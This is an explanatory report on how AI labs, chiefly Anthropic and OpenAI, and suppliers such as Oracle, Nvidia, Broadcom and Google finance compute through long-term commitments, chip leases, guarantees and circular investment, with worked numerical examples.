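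Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. About $213.8 billion was in contracts that one side could already terminate, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. The table combines the two breakdowns.

| | Due by 30 September 2027 | Due later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional or terminable | $4.3 billion | $209.5 billion | $213.8 billion |
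| Everything else | $65.5 billion | $616.1 billion | $681.6 billion |
| Total | $69.8 billion | $825.6 billion | $895.4 billion |

Nearly all of the next year's bill is therefore firm if suppliers deliver on time, but about a quarter of the later payments may never come due.

The total had risen slightly, to $900.9 billion, by 10 November, when Anthropic filed another amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the first twelve months and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the remaining $449.3 billion spread over 2031 to 2045. Annual payments therefore rise to an average of about $117 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, then fall to an average of about $30 billion. Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts for the 2030s, so the later drop is a poor guide to what it will spend.

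The twelve-month figure of $69.8 billion seems to leave out some of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX. A full year at $3.1 billion a month would cost $37 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attribute $45.8 billion of the year's payments to longer-term contracts, and another $4.3 billion is conditional or terminable. That leaves $19.7 billion, which is about what SpaceX would receive by the earliest dates on which Anthropic could leave. If the filing includes payments only up to those dates, the $895.4 billion excludes most of the SpaceX deal, and Anthropic will spend well over $69.8 billion in the year if it keeps the chips.

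### Why the October totals were lower

Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, left the overall total blank, as Rijo notes. Reporters added up the contracts described in the filing and got different totals.

Forlini's total of $542–567 billion combined $417 billion of contracts with an estimated $125–150 billion for extra Google chips between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, including the SpaceX deal at its full value, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases added. The $750 billion matches the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion of Anthropic Direct leases and the top estimate of $150 billion for the extra Google chips. A third count, in The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, fell between Forlini's total and Kahn's higher figure.

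The November total is higher than any of these, even though it excludes the extra Google chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150–175 billion in payments outside the total, and the Google chips probably account for most of that.

Anthropic can't have signed contracts for the whole difference in a week. Its minimum commitment to Google rose only from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in that time. Most of the difference probably comes from contracts missing from the October counts, including long data-centre leases like the one in Kentucky.

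### OpenAI's changing totals

OpenAI doesn't have to publish a schedule like Anthropic's. Its largest known contract is with Oracle, a software company that also rents out computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's run rate in November 2026. Oracle's contracted future revenue rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in one quarter that summer, which suggests Oracle considered the agreement binding.

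In October and November 2025, OpenAI also promised to buy $250 billion of compute from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. Its contracts with the cloud company CoreWeave were worth up to $22.4 billion. Its commitments to these four suppliers total about $610 billion, but in November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. His figure seems to have included chip deals that OpenAI wasn't bound to complete, such as the abandoned Nvidia plan and the optional part of the AMD order.

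In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, about $800 billion less than its original plan. The new figure was a spending forecast and covered about five years instead of eight, so the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI had cancelled $800 billion of contracts. At an even pace, five years of the original plan would have cost $875 billion, so the shorter period accounts for about two thirds of the drop. It accounts for more if OpenAI had planned to spend most heavily in the later years. The rest may reflect smaller plans or the removal of optional purchases.

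OpenAI has signed more contracts since it gave investors that forecast. Later in February it added $100 billion over eight years to its Amazon agreement. Nvidia's guarantee in August covers up to $105 billion of OpenAI's payments at the Ohio site, so OpenAI has presumably promised to pay about that much there. But adding every announcement to the old total could count some capacity twice, because a new site may supply compute that OpenAI had already ordered. OpenAI's current commitments are probably still in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but public information doesn't support a precise figure.

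### Reserving early or renting late

A lab has to order most of its compute before it knows how much it will sell. If it orders too little, it must turn customers away or rent more at short notice, usually at a higher price. If it orders too much, it pays for chips it doesn't need.

Suppose a lab thinks it is equally likely to need one, two or three gigawatts in two years. A gigawatt costs $10 billion a year if the lab reserves it now and $16 billion if it rents at the last minute. These figures are invented. The table shows the lab's compute bill for the year.

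| Reserved now | If it needs 1 GW | If it needs 2 GW | If it needs 3 GW | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 GW | $10 billion | $26 billion | $42 billion | $26.0 billion |
| 2 GW | $20 billion | $20 billion | $36 billion | $25.3 billion |
| 3 GW | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion | $30.0 billion |

Reserving two gigawatts is cheapest on average. In general, a lab should reserve a unit of capacity if the chance of needing it is greater than the reserved price divided by the last-minute price. Here that is 10 divided by 16, or 62.5%. The lab has a 67% chance of needing the second gigawatt and a 33% chance of needing the third, so it should reserve the second but not the third.

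The rule assumes that the lab can always rent more compute, which may not be true in a shortage. It also leaves out the risk of bankruptcy. If the lab reserves two gigawatts and needs only one, it owes $20 billion in the year when its sales are weakest. A lab without much cash might reserve only one gigawatt and accept a higher average cost.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar policy in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic planned its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. A lab that plans this way will run short of reserved compute in most years.

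That is roughly what happened in 2026, when Anthropic's sales grew quickly and it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium it paid over its long-contract prices, but a premium of about 13% would account for the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. If Anthropic paid twice the long-contract price, the premium would have been $2.5 billion.

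Much of this money probably went to SpaceX. An unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Neither company's filing confirms that these were the same payments.

Renting late may still have been the right choice. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, and without the extra chips it might have had to turn away some of that business. With hindsight it would have reserved more, but reserving that much in 2024 or 2025 would have been much riskier.

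With Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is trying to get some of the benefits of both approaches. It reserves buildings and electricity early, since these take years to arrange, and waits to order chips until it has a better idea of what it needs. It plans to use the new capacity to replace its short-term compute. This limits the cost of a bad forecast, though Anthropic may still have to pay rent on a building it doesn't need.

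SpaceX could give notice in January 2027 and take back the first part of its capacity by early April. Nearly all of the spending under Anthropic's conditional contracts comes after September 2027, so that capacity would arrive too late to replace what SpaceX took back. Anthropic's firmer contracts will deliver chips sooner, but it may have planned to use them for growth.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

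Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. If the $13.8 billion they had firmly contracted to spend by the end of September 2026 all arrived within a year, it would cover about a fifth of the $69.8 billion Anthropic must pay suppliers in the same period. The rest has to come from sales outside those contracts or from money Anthropic has already raised. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in the filing, as quoted by Kahn. It also expects its growth rate to decline.

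When costs are fixed, a small fall in sales can cause a large fall in profit. If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had been 20% lower and its costs had stayed the same, its operating loss would have been about $4.0 billion instead of $567 million. If its compute bill had also been 20% lower, the loss would have been about $2.0 billion.

Short-term compute reduces this risk because a lab can stop renting it within months if sales fall. As Anthropic replaces short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, its cost per token should fall, but its total bill will be harder to cut. Multi-year contracts with customers would help offset that.

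Anthropic can absorb a bad year. At the end of September it had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, more than twice what it owed suppliers over the next twelve months. Its stock market listing then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although existing shareholders sold a small part of the shares. A bad year will be harder to absorb when annual commitments rise above $100 billion, because Anthropic will owe its take-or-pay minimums even if customers have left or it has chosen to delay a model for safety reasons.

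## Who pays to build the data centres?

A large data centre costs billions of dollars, most of which is spent before the lab that will use the building starts paying. Banks, bond investors and cloud companies provide the money because the lab has promised to pay for the computing power later. The lab's payments often have to pass through several companies, so trouble at one can leave the others short of money.

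### One site in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a data-centre campus under construction in New Mexico, where Oracle plans to run chips for OpenAI. It belongs to Stargate, a building programme led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* describes the campus as central to Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI. The financing has four parts:

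1. OpenAI promised to buy compute from Oracle.
2. Oracle promised to rent the buildings from the site's developer.
3. The developer borrowed about $18 billion from some 20 banks. According to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, Oracle's lease helped it get the loans. The investment firm Blue Owl put in several billion dollars as an owner.
4. Oracle has to fill the buildings with chips, which it can buy itself or get from its customers.

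The banks depend more directly on Oracle's ability to pay than on OpenAI's. Dubitsky (2026), a critic of Oracle's finances, writes in *AI Patient Zero* that OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating".

Once such a site opens, the money flows the other way. OpenAI's contract averages $5 billion a month, or about $1.1 billion per gigawatt if it covers the 4.5 gigawatts that the two companies planned in July 2025. The example below uses that per-gigawatt figure, but its other numbers are made up. In it, a developer spends $15 billion on a one-gigawatt building, and a cloud company borrows $35 billion at 7.5% to buy the chips.

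| The cloud company's first month | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Payment from the lab | $1,100 million |
| Rent to the developer | –$125 million |
| Cost of the chips, spread over five years | –$583 million |
| Interest on the chip loan | –$219 million |
| Electricity, staff and repairs | –$73 million |
| Left over | $100 million |

The developer must also repay a loan. If it borrowed $12 billion at 7%, it pays $70 million a month in interest out of the $125 million it receives in rent. The cloud company keeps about nine cents of each dollar it receives, so it would lose money if the lab paid 10% less.

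### Delays, idle chips and old chips

In the summer of 2026, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the plans for Project Jupiter. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses when events outside its control may keep it from doing what it promised. Peck explains that the notice reserved Oracle's right to delay payments but didn't cancel the lease. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

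If Oracle starts paying rent later than planned, the developer has to pay the loan interest from another source. At a hypothetical 7%, interest on a fully drawn $18 billion loan would cost $105 million a month. Blue Owl and the other owners would normally lose money before the banks did. Oracle would earn nothing from the site in the meantime, and any chips it had already bought would be getting older. OpenAI would get its compute late and might have to rent more elsewhere, though it presumably wouldn't owe Oracle for capacity it hadn't received.

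The banks had planned to sell much of the Jupiter debt to other investors. 高 reports in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* that by mid-September they were offering it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and the sale had stalled. Selling all of it at those prices would cost them $1.6–2.0 billion. In November, a bank put about $500 million of data-centre loans up for auction, including $25 million of the Jupiter debt. Ehsan (2026) notes in *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* that nobody had said any of the loans were impaired, and that banks sometimes sell loans to reduce their exposure to one industry.

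Other electricity customers can also lose money if a utility builds power lines for a data centre that is then delayed or cancelled. OpenAI promised on 5 November to pay for the grid upgrades its sites need and to provide "financial assurances" against delayed or cancelled projects, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026).

Once a site opens, a lab with a take-or-pay contract must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. That protects the cloud company only as long as the lab can pay. In the example, the cloud company owes the developer $125 million a month, and owes its lenders far more, even if the lab can't pay.

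The owner of the chips bears the loss when their value falls. At an Oracle site, the owner may be Oracle or its customer. Oracle reported that, by the end of May 2026, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts. A customer that supplies its own chips keeps them when the contract ends, but they may be worth little by then.

### How Oracle raised its share

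Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in May. Its operations generated $32.0 billion in cash after operating costs, so its free cash flow, which also subtracts capital spending, was negative $23.7 billion. It expects to spend $90–95 billion in fiscal 2027.

To help pay for this, Oracle planned in June to raise $40 billion from investors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It had raised half of that from new shares by September. The other $20 billion came in early November, half from shares and half from debt. Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each and about $10 billion of notes, which fall due between 2029 and 2046 and pay 7.0% to 8.65% interest, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

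Oracle's share sale and new notes were both expensive. At the 28 October closing price of $144.54, Oracle could have raised the same money by selling about 69 million shares. The notes will add $700–865 million a year in interest to the roughly $1.4 billion it already pays each quarter.

Beyond the $40 billion, Oracle still has to cover $50–55 billion of this year's planned capital spending. Much of that should come from its own operations. Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of operating cash flow for the quarter to August, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion. Customers' advance payments probably account for part of that cash, since operating cash flow can hardly exceed revenue unless customers pay early or the company delays its own bills.

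Vendor financing also reduces the cash Oracle needs upfront. If a supplier delivers $5 billion of equipment and lets Oracle pay over three years, Oracle can begin charging OpenAI before it has paid for most of the equipment. But Oracle must still pay the $5 billion even if OpenAI stops paying. In *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, Ehsan (2026) considers this financing the weakest part of Oracle's plan because it moves obligations to partners and leaves Oracle dependent on a few large AI customers.

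On 20 November, Oracle said it had secured "all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It counted vendor financing as already in place and described further talks with vendors as "just additional options", but didn't name the vendors or give an amount. It reported progress at its two Texas campuses, Abilene and Shackelford, but didn't mention New Mexico. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, quotes the full statement.

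"Fully funded" here depends partly on forecasts. Oracle expects capital spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, which starts in December 2027, and to exceed $30 billion in fiscal 2029. It also expects to turn about half of its $664 billion of contracted future revenue into sales within three years. That is an average of about $111 billion a year from existing contracts alone, compared with the $90 billion of total revenue it forecasts for fiscal 2027.

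Dubitsky estimates that about 45% of the contracted revenue depends on OpenAI. In an internal presentation from July, which 高 cites from the Financial Times, OpenAI forecast that from 2026 to 2030 it would spend $278 billion more than it took in. It will therefore need new money from investors or lenders to keep paying Oracle, even if its sales grow as planned.

Investors had become much less confident in Oracle by autumn. The credit-rating company S&P downgraded Oracle in July to BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating. By 12 November, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost about $3 a year, up from less than 60 cents twelve months before. Peck found that Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77% of their face value in September, although long-dated bonds also lose value when interest rates rise.

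Oracle's shares fell 8.5% to $101.19 on the day of its statement, before the statement came out. Investors who had paid $116 earlier in the month had lost about 13%. 金融界's *AI融资压力缓解的信号! 甲骨文重磅官宣OpenAI大单履约资金落实，盘后股价强劲反弹* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell about 14% the same day, so much of the drop probably had little to do with Oracle. Oracle's shares rose a little over 3% after the statement.

Estimates of Oracle's debt burden differ widely. Oracle aims to bring its debt, minus its cash, below 3.5 times its yearly earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) in fiscal 2029. Dubitsky puts its present burden at 9.3 times earnings and argues it deserves a junk rating. He points to roughly $300 billion of leases and equipment orders on top of its $135 billion of debt. Those are real obligations, but most of the leases are for buildings that should also bring in revenue. Oracle's ability to pay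 depends heavily on whether the buildings open on time and OpenAI keeps paying for them.

### Chip loans and chip leases

A company can also borrow against its chips. If it stops paying, the lender can take the chips and sell them or rent them out. In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone, with its Nvidia chips as security. Ehsan reports that by mid-2026 CoreWeave had nearly $9 of debt for every dollar of shareholders' equity and was paying $640 million a quarter in interest.

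In a chip lease, the company that uses the chips never owns them. One of Anthropic's leases covers more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. In May 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for the lease, according to The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the deal closed in June at $34.5 billion.

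The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company set up to own particular assets and borrow against them). It buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the lenders. The rent would be about $670 million a month if it repaid all of the debt at an average interest rate of 6%.

Because the chips are held in a separate company, the lenders' claim is on specific racks and one lease. Anthropic owes the rent but doesn't directly owe the lenders the $34.5 billion. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which should keep them from lending the full amount against chips that don't exist yet.

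Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, guarantees part of the debt:

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers any shortfall on the A1 and A2 notes, up to a reported $29 billion. The B investors have no guarantee and are repaid last, so they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, since the A2 investors also benefit from being repaid before the B investors.

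The guarantee makes lending to a project for Anthropic look a lot like lending to Broadcom. In November, Oracle paid between 7.0% and 8.65% on its own notes, more than the A2 rate. This suggests that a strong guarantor can matter more to lenders than which company uses the chips. The comparison is rough, because the notes run for different lengths of time and markets had fallen since June.

Google provides similar support for buildings. At Lake Mariner, a site in New York State, project companies owned by the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build 378 megawatts of capacity. The data-centre operator Fluidstack will rent it for at least ten years and supply it to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Its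 guarantee starts only when the lease does, so TeraWulf has to cover the cost of finishing the buildings.

Epoch AI counts five such sites, with a combined $15.2 billion of debt and 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The debt on the chips is roughly three times as much per gigawatt, although the chips will probably wear out or become obsolete long before the buildings do.

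In August, Epoch AI concluded from these deals that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. But banks had trouble selling the Jupiter loans a month later, and Oracle paid high rates in November. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which could require almost $700 billion at the price of the TPU lease. Lenders' willingness to supply $35 billion is weak evidence that they would supply twenty times as much, and there is a limit to how much debt even Broadcom can guarantee.

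### How long does a chip last?

A company that buys chips doesn't count the whole price as a cost in the first year. It spreads the price over the years in which it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. Suppose a cloud company pays $12 billion for chips that bring in $3 billion a year after electricity, rent and other running costs:

| Assumed life | Depreciation per year | Reported profit or loss per year |
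| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years | $4 billion | –$1 billion |
| Four years | $3 billion | $0 |
| Six years | $2 billion | +$1 billion |

The chips and the cash are the same in every row. If the company assumes the chips will be useful for six years but nobody wants them after four, it will have reported $4 billion of profit by then and still have $4 billion of the chips' cost left to deduct. Writing off that remaining cost cancels the earlier profit.

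A working chip can become a bad investment when its site is short of power, because the owner may earn more by replacing it with a more efficient one. A chip shortage has the opposite effect, because customers will pay for older chips if they can't get better ones.

There is some evidence that older chips remain useful. Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*, an automated summary of Oracle's June presentation, says 97.5% of its GPUs were in use and customers had renewed 92% of those whose contracts were ending. That supports a useful life longer than the three years some sceptics assume. But the figures come from a period when demand exceeded supply, so they don't show what the same chips would earn in a glut.

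The assumed lifespan of chips will matter more as Oracle puts its new equipment into use. Oracle's depreciation nearly doubled to $7.6 billion in fiscal 2026, but was still far below its capital spending of $55.7 billion. If Oracle put $60 billion of chips into service, depreciation would add $10 billion a year to its costs over six years, or $15 billion a year over four. The $5 billion difference is nearly a fifth of Oracle's annual operating profit, based on its results for the quarter to August.

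Lenders care about the chips' resale value as well as their accounting life. If the tenant pays throughout a five-year lease, lenders get their money back even if the chips are worthless afterwards. If the tenant stops paying in the third year, the lenders need someone else to rent or buy three-year-old chips.

### Anthropic takes on more of the building

When Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Amazon has to find the building, electricity and chips. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, Anthropic arranges more of this itself. The programme's first dedicated site opened in 2026. Anthropic hopes to save money over time and to depend less on cloud companies that also compete with it. Anthropic warned in its filing, Forlini notes, that those companies could "prioritize their own compute needs".

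So far, Anthropic is moving towards leasing chips more than buying them. At the price of the TPU deal, its $482 million of capital spending in the first half of 2026 would buy only about 14 megawatts of chips. Its commitments under leases that had been signed but had not yet started grew from $50.2 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion in June, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). But Anthropic expects capital spending, along with leases and similar commitments, to make up a growing share of its infrastructure costs.

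Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry when it arranges its own sites. Some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. If it needs less computing than it expected, it can let a five-year chip lease end but must keep paying for the power. At sites powered by natural gas, it pays for the fuel, with no cap on the cost. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's electricity contract, so it supports a supplier's credit as Google and Broadcom support Anthropic's own projects.

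### What the labs raise themselves

The labs sell shares to cover losses and research, and to reassure landlords and lenders that they can keep paying. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), the May round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, so at most $50 billion was newly committed.

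Reports put Anthropic's November stock-market listing at $81.3 billion, or about 980 million shares at $83 each. At that price, the final count of 1.127 billion shares comes to $93.5 billion. The extra 15% probably came from the underwriters' option to buy more shares from the company, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes. Anthropic received less than the headline figure because it paid the banks a fee and didn't get the money from shares that existing owners sold.

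OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in March, and investors wired it another $11 billion on 6 November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). At the time, the November round was expected to bring in up to $9 billion more. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so the first $11 billion would cover about three months.

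OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. It expects to burn $85 billion in cash in 2026 and 2027. If its July forecast still holds, it will burn about $190 billion more from 2028 to 2030, about twice what Anthropic's listing raised.

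## Does money moving between labs and suppliers overstate demand?

A sale is normally good evidence of demand because the buyer gave up money for the product, but it is weaker evidence when the seller supplied that money. Critics argue that this often happens in AI through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a lab, the lab spends the money on the supplier's chips or computing, and both companies report growth before any outside customer has paid for anything. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, observed that almost every article raising concerns about an AI bust mentioned such deals.

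Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms from 2021 to 2025 (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026, *Circular relationships among AI firms*). They called a relationship circular if one firm also supplied the other at any time in those five years. By value, 55.2% of investment in AI firms came from other AI firms, and 46.4% of that was circular, so circular investment made up about a quarter of all investment in AI firms.

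The true share of supplier money is probably lower. The economists couldn't see how much each investor contributed to a funding round, so a $10 billion round with $1 billion from a supplier counts as $10 billion of circular investment. The figures also describe investment, so they don't mean that a quarter of AI firms' sales are circular.

### What one investment does to the accounts

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab. The lab spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. Other investors later buy shares in the lab at twice the price the chipmaker paid, and then the lab fails. The table shows the chipmaker's accounts, ignoring tax.

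| Event | Sales | Profit or loss | Change in cash | Value of its shares afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaker buys shares | $0 | $0 | –$10 billion | $10 billion |
| Lab buys chips | $10 billion | +$7 billion | +$7 billion | $10 billion |
| Others pay twice the price | $0 | +$10 billion | $0 | $20 billion |
| Lab fails | $0 | –$20 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $10 billion | –$3 billion | –$3 billion | |

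Just before the lab fails, the chipmaker has reported $17 billion of profit but has $3 billion less cash than it started with. Its accounts eventually show the $3 billion loss, since it has in effect given away chips that cost it that much. But it reported the profit first, and the $10 billion stays in its record of past sales.

If the lab succeeds instead, the chipmaker will have made a very good investment, but its original sale to the lab still wasn't evidence that anyone outside the two companies wanted AI.

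The loop is also hard to see in a cash flow statement. Companies list share purchases under investing and customers' payments under operations, so the chipmaker's operations appear to have brought in $7 billion. A supplier that buys a customer's shares at a fair price reports its sale to that customer in full, because the shares are worth what it paid. By contrast, US accounting rules generally make a supplier subtract the value of shares it gives a customer from its sales, as with the warrant AMD gave OpenAI.

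The lab gets chips and a higher valuation from the deal, but no revenue. Its revenue rises only when someone buys its products, though that buyer can also be an investor. Cape Fear Advisors found that about 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million).

### Lucent and Nvidia

Critics often point to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. According to the CFA Institute, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel financed companies building phone and internet networks, and those companies used the money to buy switches and routers. The venture investor Tunguz puts Lucent's commitments to customers at $8.1 billion, Nortel's at $3.1 billion and Cisco's at $2.4 billion. Lucent's commitments equaled about 21% of its 1999 revenue of $37.9 billion.

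By 2002 Lucent's revenue had fallen 69%, to $11.8 billion, partly because it had spun off two large divisions. Vendor financing can't explain all of the remaining drop, because Lucent had financed only a fraction of its sales, and network builders with other sources of money also stopped buying. Vendor financing seems to have made the boom larger and the losses worse, but this history doesn't show that sales would have held up without it.

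Nvidia's financial ties to other companies are larger than Lucent's were, even relative to sales. *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that Nvidia's holdings of other companies' shares rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July. The July holdings equal about 24% of a year's sales at the July quarter's pace, based on the quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion reported in *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis). Adding the guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's site in Ohio raises the total to at most about 52%.

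This comparison probably makes Nvidia look worse than it should. The $93.9 billion is a market value, so it includes gains on shares Nvidia bought for less, and not all of the companies are large customers. The guarantee is a maximum that Nvidia may never have to pay.

Lee describes a longer loop involving SoftBank, which sent OpenAI $10 billion on 1 October that it had raised by selling bonds the month before. OpenAI pays rent on the Ohio site to an energy company linked to SoftBank, and buys chips from Nvidia, which owns shares in OpenAI and guarantees the rent. Some of the money entering this loop came from bondholders, who are owed repayment whether or not OpenAI's customers pay for the site's output.

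The case for Nvidia rests largely on its cash. The Financial Times column *Nvidia's chips may be novel, but its 'circular financing' isn't* (2026) put Nvidia's liquid assets at $80 billion and its operating cash flow at around $200 billion a year. About six months of that cash flow would cover the whole Ohio guarantee. But the column warned that guarantees are riskier than shares. A shareholder can lose only what it paid, while a guarantor can face a large new bill just when its customers have stopped buying.

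Nvidia's investments could also have produced only a limited share of its revenue. In October 2025, UBS's *Should recent AI financing deals be a cause for concern?* estimated that the planned OpenAI deal would supply up to 13% of Nvidia's projected 2026 revenue. That plan fell through, but a newer calculation gives a similar share. Nvidia put a net $31.0 billion into private companies in the six months to July 2026. If every dollar had come back as orders, it would have paid for about 16% of half a year's sales at the July quarter's pace. This calculation leaves out Nvidia's guarantees, which also help customers buy chips without putting in cash at the start.

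The US Federal Reserve made a similar comparison in its November *Financial Stability Report*. It found that AI investment may soon outpace the telecom boom, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. It also noted that the big cloud companies' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year. That difference from the telecom boom is shrinking. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for AI computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Amazon's free cash flow for the year to September was negative $42.4 billion.

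### How much of the labs' spending do customers cover?

Anthropic's customers now pay enough to cover its whole compute bill. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they spent on compute and everything else. Amazon and Google invested about $20 billion in Anthropic over the same period, slightly more than its compute expense of $18.9 billion. Anthropic could have paid its bills for those months without their money, but its cash reserves would have been smaller.

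In *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, Baker (2026) argues that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, either directly or indirectly, because their investments encouraged other investors to put in money. This argument fits Anthropic's earlier years better than 2026.

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was less than 70% of its compute expense, so investors had to cover at least 30%. Amazon had supplied about a sixth of the roughly $46 billion Anthropic had raised by then, and Google had added more. Money from these two suppliers may therefore have paid for about a tenth of the compute. Their indirect effect could have been much larger if their backing drew in other investors, but nobody can observe how much those investors would have put in without it.

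Anthropic also gets some of its revenue from its suppliers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy its models. Even if all five of Anthropic's largest customers were suppliers, removing the $8.3 billion they paid would leave $24.9 billion of revenue. That is still well above the compute expense, though slightly below Anthropic's total running costs. Some of the remaining customers are start-ups spending venture capital, and the available figures don't show how much of their money originally came from AI suppliers.

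OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered about 48% of its adjusted costs, so investors had to cover the rest.

OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in early 2026 allows a rough estimate of the suppliers' part of that. Without the $35 billion that Amazon promised only on certain conditions, the round totaled $87 billion, of which Nvidia and Amazon supplied $45 billion, or 52%. If OpenAI spends money from all these investors at the same rate, suppliers paid for about 27% of its costs in the third quarter. The estimate would be higher if SoftBank were counted as a supplier because of the Ohio site, and lower if Nvidia hadn't yet paid its full $30 billion or OpenAI was still spending money from earlier rounds.

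Defenders also argue that the chips are in use. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon installed new capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He had said over the summer that Amazon couldn't meet all of this year's demand even with $220 billion of capital spending, according to an earlier Associated Press report (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

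That is good evidence that the chips suppliers sell are being used, but weaker evidence of demand from outside the industry, because labs are among the customers. Anthropic, for example, spends most of its compute budget on research and training. Those chips may be in use all day, but the revenue that work brings in from outside customers depends on how well future models sell.

Labs may account for a much larger share of a cloud company's growth than of its total sales. Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter cloud sales of $46.0 billion, up about $13 billion from a year earlier. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages about $2.8 billion a quarter, and the $100 billion that OpenAI added to its Amazon contract in February averages $3.1 billion a quarter. Together, these amounts would make up 13% of Amazon's cloud sales for the quarter, and 45% of the growth if Amazon was receiving none of that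 money a year earlier.

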